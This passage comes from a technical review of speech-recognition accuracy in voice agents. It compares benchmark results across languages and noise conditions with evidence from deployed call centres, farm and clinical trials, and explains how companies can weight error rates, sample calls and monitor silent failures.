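The researchers also added accents, noise and turn-taking separately to the shop's clean calls. Averaged over the three agents, accents lowered the success rate by 10 points, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. All three together lowered it by 17. Accents lowered the success rate of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1. xAI's agent did 4 points better when the caller interrupted and coughed, but differences of a few points for a single agent could be chance, since a success rate near 50% on 114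 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points. A speech synthesiser produced the accents from written instructions, and Ray and colleagues call these results indicative, not definitive.

The agents had different problems with turn-taking on realistic calls. OpenAI's agent replied to every turn but also reacted to about 94% of the murmurs, coughs and asides it should have ignored. xAI's agent interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns. Google's agent left 19% of turns unanswered, compared with 4% on clean calls.

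*Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), Soham Ray's abstract for a QCon AI talk scheduled for mid-December, attributes 94.8% of agent failures to problems with general conversational skills such as turn-taking, handling interruptions and repairing misunderstandings. Ray writes that the cause is rarely a single bad transcription. But misunderstandings often start with a misheard word, so the figure doesn't separate recognition errors from other failures.

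### Whether English results predict other languages

*EVA-Bench* (2026), from the software company ServiceNow, uses simulated calls for 213 business scenarios. It automatically checks the simulated caller for mistakes, reruns faulty calls, and then scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately. None of the 12 systems in the original English-language test scored above 0.5 on both at the first attempt. Results also varied a lot between attempts. For accuracy, the share of scenarios that a system solved at least once was a median of 0.44 higher than the share it solved every time. Variation of this size would also affect τ-voice, where chance probably explains why some tasks succeeded on clean calls but failed on realistic ones.

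In December 2026 ServiceNow extended the test to nine languages, keeping the tasks and business rules the same. Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written summary published without human review, gives the results for six systems. Accuracy in the other languages averaged 17 points lower than in English. The gap was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese.

The ranking changed too. Cartesia's agent fell from 0.86 in English to 0.32 in Japanese, and ElevenLabs' fell from 0.79 to 0.26, which put both behind Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 0.50. A company with Japanese callers could therefore have picked the wrong system by relying on the English scores. The small average loss in German suggests that English scores are at least a fair guide to the level of accuracy in that language.

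Cartesia's agent solved 86% of scenarios in English but only 7% in all nine languages. The 7% figure exaggerates how often a caller would encounter failure, because each caller needs only one language, while a single failure in any language rules a scenario out. An agent that solved 75% of scenarios in each language, with independent failures, would solve only 7.5% in all nine (0.75⁹).

In τ-Multilingual, scores in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 points of English, while Mandarin was 8.4 points lower and Korean 14.7. Much of the drop in Korean and Mandarin came from agents failing to find the caller's account. OpenAI's and Google's models found the exact record in 81 to 85% of English calls, 60 to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26 to 56% of Korean calls.

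Many of those failures only looked like recognition errors. Korean and Chinese callers give the family name first, and the agents often entered the two names in the wrong order, a mistake that a perfect transcript would not have prevented. In Mandarin, this could happen even when the caller had spelled the name correctly in Latin letters.

Scores also differ between languages when there is no audio. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) tests the language models inside voice agents using text alone, and all but one scored highest in English. One model scored 30 points lower in Marathi than in English. The scenarios were not matched translations, so some languages may have had harder ones. Still, the losses in ServiceNow's test can't simply be attributed to worse speech recognition.

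### Speech-to-speech models and the need for transcripts

A speech-to-speech model produces no intermediate transcript that could contain errors, and it can use tone of voice and hesitation, which plain text leaves out. If all voice agents worked this way, the accuracy of separate recognisers might seem to matter only for captions and dictation.

But all three agents in τ-voice work this way, and they still got names and email addresses wrong. To find an account, the model has to write the caller's name into a database query, and it must spell the name as exactly as a transcript would. An evaluator could check whether those queries contain the right names and numbers, much as entity match does for transcripts.

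τ-voice doesn't show whether speech-to-speech models mishear more or less than a chain with a separate recogniser, because it tested no chains. ServiceNow's work covers both designs. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, its first tests of 20 systems found that misheard names and failures in multi-step tasks were the main problems. In EVA-Bench, accents and noise lowered some scores by as much as 0.31 on average, and the effect varied between designs and between individual systems. Neither result suggests that removing the transcript solves the problem.

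Transcripts also help a company work out why a call failed. In a chain, an engineer can compare the recording, the transcript and the database query. The recogniser made the mistake if the transcript has the wrong surname, and the language model did if only the query is wrong. With a speech-to-speech model, any transcript of the caller may come from a separate recogniser running alongside, so it can be correct where the agent misheard, or wrong where the agent understood.

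Transcripts are imperfect even in a chain. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents*, which introduces tools for judging recordings directly, warns that a transcript can look complete even when words have been changed or left out. An auditor can search thousands of calls by transcript, but needs the recording to confirm what a caller said.

### What synthetic callers leave out

Simulated callers are more patient than real ones. In τ-Multilingual, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast solved the most tasks in every language, 75.1% on average. But its calls averaged 24.7 minutes, about twice as long as the other models' calls, and some real customers would have hung up. The callers in τ-voice also never forget the facts they are given, and they spell names with clear pauses between the letters. They receive the agent's words as text, so they never mishear a question. The database returns results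 instantly, so the calls have none of the silences that a slow computer system causes.

Other features make the calls harder. Simulated callers are told to start vaguely and reveal details only when asked, while many real customers volunteer more. Simulated callers also make mistakes. In τ-voice, the caller made the first mistake in 14 of the 91 failures traced. In τ-Multilingual, reviewers blamed the caller for only 5 of 104 failed calls.

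The callers' voices are synthetic, and synthetic speech can be easier or harder to recognise than real speech. Simulated callers also differ from real ones in patience and openness, so a success rate of 38% could be too high or too low for real calls. Comparisons between agents tested with the same simulated callers are more reliable, although an agent that does badly with one synthesiser's version of an accent might do well with people who have that accent.

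Real recordings avoid the problem of synthetic voices but can't respond to the agent. *Jarvis* (2026), a study of how to coordinate the parts of a voice agent, also uses Full-Duplex-Bench v3. This test plays 100 recordings of people making multi-step requests, with natural hesitations and self-corrections.

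## Evidence from deployed systems

Only calls from real customers have both human voices and callers who react to the agent. But few published studies measure recognition on these calls, and one of the few direct comparisons with benchmark scores is from 2020.

### Call-centre conversations in 2020

In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, most of them at the call-centre technology company Avaya, tested three commercial recognisers on 50 phone calls between customers and call-centre staff. The recordings lasted 8.5 hours and contained 2.2 hours of speech, which two professionals transcribed. The researchers also tested the recognisers on two older public telephone datasets, Switchboard and CallHome. The table gives the WERs, with the best published results cited in the paper.

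| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system 1 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Commercial system 2 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Commercial system 3 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| Best published result | 5 | 9 | – |

The commercial systems' error rates on the call-centre calls were two to four times the best published rates. But their error rates on the public collections were also about twice the published ones, which means much of the gap has nothing to do with the callers. Szymański and colleagues give two likely reasons. Research systems usually receive recordings already cut into utterances, while the commercial ones received five-minute stretches and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also often use a language model fitted to the dataset's own training text.

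The three systems did only 0.2 to 0.7 points worse on the call-centre calls than on CallHome, and they ranked in the same order on both, though this would happen by chance one time in six. Still, CallHome, a public test of telephone speech, predicted the level of error well when run the way a company would run the recogniser.

The average combined kinds of call with very different error rates. The best system had a WER of 13.7% on calls to one insurance business and 21.0% on travel bookings, which contain more dates, places, prices and company names.

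These error rates come from 2020 recognisers transcribing customers' conversations with other people. Szymański and colleagues note that most people use shorter and simpler phrases with a machine, which may be easier to recognise. Legal constraints prevented the researchers from releasing the recordings or naming the three systems, so others cannot repeat the test with newer systems.

### A 2026 study with unidentified callers

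Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, examined 242 voice-agent conversations, 120 with a shop and 122 with a phone company. They work at Sprinklr, which sells customer service software. They report frequent recognition errors in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. The agent often misheard phone numbers that callers gave in the requested format, which led to repeated prompts and more transfers to staff. It also got some names wrong even after callers spelled them out. The study gives no counts for any of these problems.

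The Sprinklr study also doesn't say who the callers were. They were probably simulated, as in its companion study, *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), which introduced the scoring method. There, a language model played the caller and a speech synthesiser read its lines aloud. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a set of written customer service tasks from the same family as τ-voice. Both Sprinklr studies cover a shop and a phone company and compare the same three ways of telling the agent about the caller.

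The two studies' scores also match. Singh and colleagues publish human scores and the ratios of those scores to GPT-4.1's. Dividing the human scores by these ratios gives GPT-4.1 scores of 0.475, 0.487 and 0.477 for accuracy on critical details in the phone company's calls. The companion study lists 0.47, 0.49 and 0.48. The callers were therefore very probably simulated, although the companion study's design also allows people to take part.

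The study is therefore better read as another simulated test, and its results match τ-voice's on which details agents mishear. It also estimates how often an agent still reached the caller's goal after a recognition error. Three annotators put this at 4 to 27% for the phone company and 20 to 65% for the shop, depending on the annotator and the setting. Recovery was evidently difficult, but the annotators disagreed too much for a precise figure. The transfers to staff were simulated too, so they don't measure how often real customers are transferred.

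### Field trials with farmers and shopkeepers

In 2026 the Kenyan company MsingiAI spent a week in Busia and Ahero testing its voice agent, Nia, with farmers who use the Hello Tractor service. *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the trial using the company's own record and an IEEE Spectrum article. Farmers called from ordinary phones and could switch between Swahili and English. MsingiAI noted background noise and occasional hallucinations, and later made improvements, including having the agent ask when it had not heard something clearly. Calls used the farmers' airtime, so each repetition could cost them money.

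The account gives no error rate for the trial. IEEE Spectrum did report a WER of 3.24% for Swahili, but this came from a separate experiment on 1,000 clips of read speech from Common Voice, so it doesn't indicate how often Nia misheard farmers. Researchers told the magazine that Kenyans may switch languages within a sentence or even a word, and that accents change how place names are pronounced.

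In India, the company Farm Vaidya built a telephone agent for farmers who speak Telugu. Babu and Ramadugo, in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, report that openly available recognisers had error rates of 50% or more in field conditions. They attribute this to dialects, slang and noisy farms. The company recorded conversations in villages and collected more than 5,000 local terms that existing datasets lacked, many of them for crops and pests. But the article doesn't describe the test recordings or the scoring, and its second author runs the company. The error rates suggest that recognition is much worse in deployment, but the article doesn't separate the effects of noise, dialect and vocabulary.

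ICTworks describes a failure in Dukawalla, a voice tool for small African businesses. An owner was dictating sales figures while his neighbour spoke French, and the recogniser couldn't determine the language and failed completely. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Clinical calls and short answers

*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) analyses 30 calls to a deployed clinical voice agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long, whereas the shortest clip in the private set that Artificial Analysis designed for voice agents lasts eight seconds. Recognisers did badly on very short clips in WildASR, so a test made of long prompts leaves out the short turns that are common in these calls and difficult to recognise.

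In a consultation, sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can mean yes and no. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of clinical studies, cites an evaluation in which Google's and Amazon's systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. A scoring rule that doesn't count missing backchannels as errors, like the one that reordered systems on Switchboard, would hide this failure. The review also reports that systems almost never transcribed the drug name "metoprolol succinate" correctly. Because the review covers earlier studies, newer recognisers may do better on both.

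### Why field evidence is scarce

Customer calls contain names, addresses, account numbers and sometimes medical details. A company may have permission to record a call for its own use but not to publish it. Removing the personal details would also remove many of the words that recognisers get wrong.

A live call has no reference transcript, so somebody has to listen and write one. Checking whether the agent did what the caller wanted takes even longer. Singh and colleagues' reviewers got through 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day. Of the 19 studies reviewed in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, 11 measured transcription, 17 measured the language model's output, and only a handful tested the whole process from the original audio to the finished clinical document.

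Companies have little reason to publish their failures, and those that do publish often have something to sell. This can bias results in either direction, because a vendor gains from reporting that its own agent works, and Farm Vaidya also gains from reporting that free alternatives to its product don't.

Leaving out callers who give up can make a bad system look good. Suppose 1,000 people call and 100 hang up after the agent misunderstands them twice. If 45 of the remaining 900 calls fail, the failure rate among completed calls is 5%. If the hang-ups also count as failures, the rate for all calls is 14.5%. Neither figure includes people who stopped calling after an earlier bad experience.

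### Error rates as a weighted mix

A company can still measure recognition on its own calls without publishing anything. The result depends on who is calling as well as on the recogniser. If the company divides its speech into groups that cover everything and don't overlap, then

deployment WER = sum over groups of (share of words × WER)

A group's share of words is its fraction of all words in the reference transcripts. The formula is exact if evaluators divide the total errors from all calls by the total number of reference words. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) pools errors this way for each of three voice-agent systems. Averaging the WERs of individual calls gives a different result, because a ten-word call then counts as much as a thousand-word call.

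The table shows an invented company before and after it starts advertising in a new region. All figures are percentages, and a group's contribution is its share multiplied by its WER.

| Callers | WER | Share before | Contribution before | Share after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet line | 4 | 70 | 2.8 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Noisy line | 15 | 20 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Noisy line, unfamiliar accent | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 20 | 8.0 |
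| All | – | 100 | 9.8 | 100 | 13.4 |

The overall WER rises from 9.8% to 13.4% although the recogniser is the same. Before the campaign, the hardest group accounts for a tenth of the words but 41% of the errors. A benchmark of recordings like those in the first row would give a WER of 4% in both periods.

The mix can also determine which recogniser is better. Suppose a rival has WERs of 2%, 15% and 50% on the same three groups. Its overall WER is lower before the campaign (9.4% against 9.8%) but higher afterwards (14.2% against 13.4%). If the middle group still has 20% of the words, the rival is better only while the hardest group has less than about 13%. A public average can't show which recogniser is better for the company, because it is based on the benchmark's mix instead of the company's.

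Weighting by words suits voice agents poorly because short answers count for little. If 59% of turns average 1.5 words and the rest average 12, the short turns contain only 15% of the words. A recogniser could get many of them wrong, including a "yes" that confirms a payment, without much effect on its WER. Callers who hang up early also contribute few words, and those who have to repeat themselves contribute extra. A company therefore needs to measure failed calls as well as WER.

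### Sampling and transcribing calls

A team that has permission to use its recordings could proceed as follows:

1. Draw calls at random from several weeks, including calls that ended in a transfer or a hang-up. Many different callers are better than many calls from a few.
2. Take extra calls from small groups that matter, such as callers with a particular accent. When calculating the overall WER, weight each group by its true share of words, not its share of the sample.
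3. Have two people transcribe each call separately from the audio, following the same style guide, and have a third settle the differences. The rate at which the first two disagree gives an idea of the floor on the measured error rate.
4. Mark the names, numbers and other details that the agent needed, and check whether each one survived in the transcript.
5. Report WER, critical details and failed calls separately for each group, with the number of callers and a confidence interval.

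Correcting a machine's draft takes less work than transcribing from scratch. For *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, two team members listened to all 40 recordings of an AI telephone survey and corrected the agent's own transcripts to make the references. As with Hume's references, some of the draft's mistakes may remain. A team could check for this by transcribing a small part of the sample from scratch and comparing the error rates under the two sets of references.

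Calls can be grouped by region, language or type of request using call records, but some other groupings require listening to the recordings. Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, tested Amazon's transcription service on recordings of home-care visits and of telephone calls with patients. Staff rated the clarity of each recording as low, medium or high, and the ratings were similar for visits and calls. Sound quality alone would therefore be unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy between the two.

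Scoring live systems also requires a rule for the end of a call, when the last words may not reach the transcript before the line closes. The Spanish negotiation study left out the final line if the call ended within four seconds of it. This affected 13 calls with one system, four with another and none with the third. Without the rule, words transcribed too late would have counted as missed. The study also calculated a separate error rate for sums of money, the words that mattered most in its calls.

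### How many calls a comparison needs

Suppose 5% of calls fail with one system and 8% with another. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of calls it needs for each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,050

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much outcomes vary from call to call. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small differences takes many calls. Telling 5% from 6.5% would take about 3,770 calls per system.

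One person working at the pace of Singh and colleagues' reviewers would need 140 to 210 working days to check 2,100 calls. Deciding only whether a call failed should be faster, because those reviewers compared each conversation with two other versions of it. The estimate of 2,100 is for independent calls, so the team needs to check more if the same people call repeatedly.

Running both recognisers on the same recordings can reduce the number considerably. The team then counts a failure when a transcript gets a critical detail wrong, and only calls on which the two systems differ help to separate them. Suppose both fail on 4% of calls, only the first on 1% and only the second on 4%. The totals are still 5% and 8%, but the number of calls is now roughly

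n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.04) / (0.04 − 0.01)² ≈ 435

If the two systems' failures were unrelated, the team would still need about 1,060 calls, though the same recordings would serve for both.

This shortcut works for comparing transcripts but not complete agents, because a recorded caller can't respond to a different agent. To compare complete agents, a company has to assign incoming calls to them at random, which again requires about 1,050 calls per agent.

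Small groups of callers need their own samples. In a random sample of 1,050 calls, a group that makes up a tenth of callers has about 105. If 30% of those fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 39%. That is enough to show that the group's failure rate is much higher than an average of 5%, but not to choose between two recognisers for that group.

### Monitoring without reference transcripts

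A company can't transcribe every call, but it can check all of them for signs of mishearing. These signs include the agent asking the same question twice, the caller starting to spell or saying "no, I said", a database search finding nothing, and the call ending in a transfer or a hang-up. Software can count most of these events from logs. If repeated prompts rise among callers from one region, for instance, the team knows to sample and transcribe calls from that region next.

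Counts of how many turns an agent takes to recover from an error need exact definitions. Singh and colleagues' three annotators averaged 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns for the same set of phone company calls. Across all the phone company's calls, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.4 turns, compared with 1.7 for the first annotator. A language model can read thousands of conversations cheaply, but a company would have to check its counts against people's before relying on them.

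An agent may repeat a prompt even when the recogniser worked, because the agent cut the caller off or the language model lost the answer. More seriously, a plausible wrong value causes no repeated prompt. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and the agent doesn't read the order back, the logs show no sign of the error. An agent that stops asking for confirmation will repeat fewer prompts and may make more mistakes.

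A team can estimate these silent failures by also transcribing some calls without warning signs. Suppose 10% of calls contain a repeated prompt, and the team checks 200 calls with one and 200 without. If 40% of the first group and 2% of the second failed, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2%, or 5.8%. Nearly a third of the failures (1.8 of the 5.8 points) would be in calls without a repeated prompt, which the monitoring would not have flagged.

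Searching transcripts for signs of frustration can also miss it, because a single word can sound annoyed but look neutral in writing. *Does the Voice Matter?* tested this on the clinical calls. Of 39 frustrated one-word turns, each of five language models flagged only three or four. Of the turns that the transcript-based method confidently classed as calm, 13.0% were frustrated. Giving models the audio and telling them to attend to how the patient spoke reduced this to 6.9%, but the instruction didn't help every model. The test covered only 30 calls, so these rates could differ elsewhere.

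The agent's next reply can show what it understood, which is useful for speech-to-speech models that produce no transcript of their own. In the Spanish negotiation calls, the other party corrected a price from 18,000 to 18,500. An agent that then named or offered 18,500 had understood the correction, while one that attributed 18,000 to the other party had not. Many replies don't show whether the agent understood, since it can make a counteroffer without repeating the price. Later events, such as a returned parcel, a missed appointment or a second call from the same customer the next day, can reveal some of the remaining errors.
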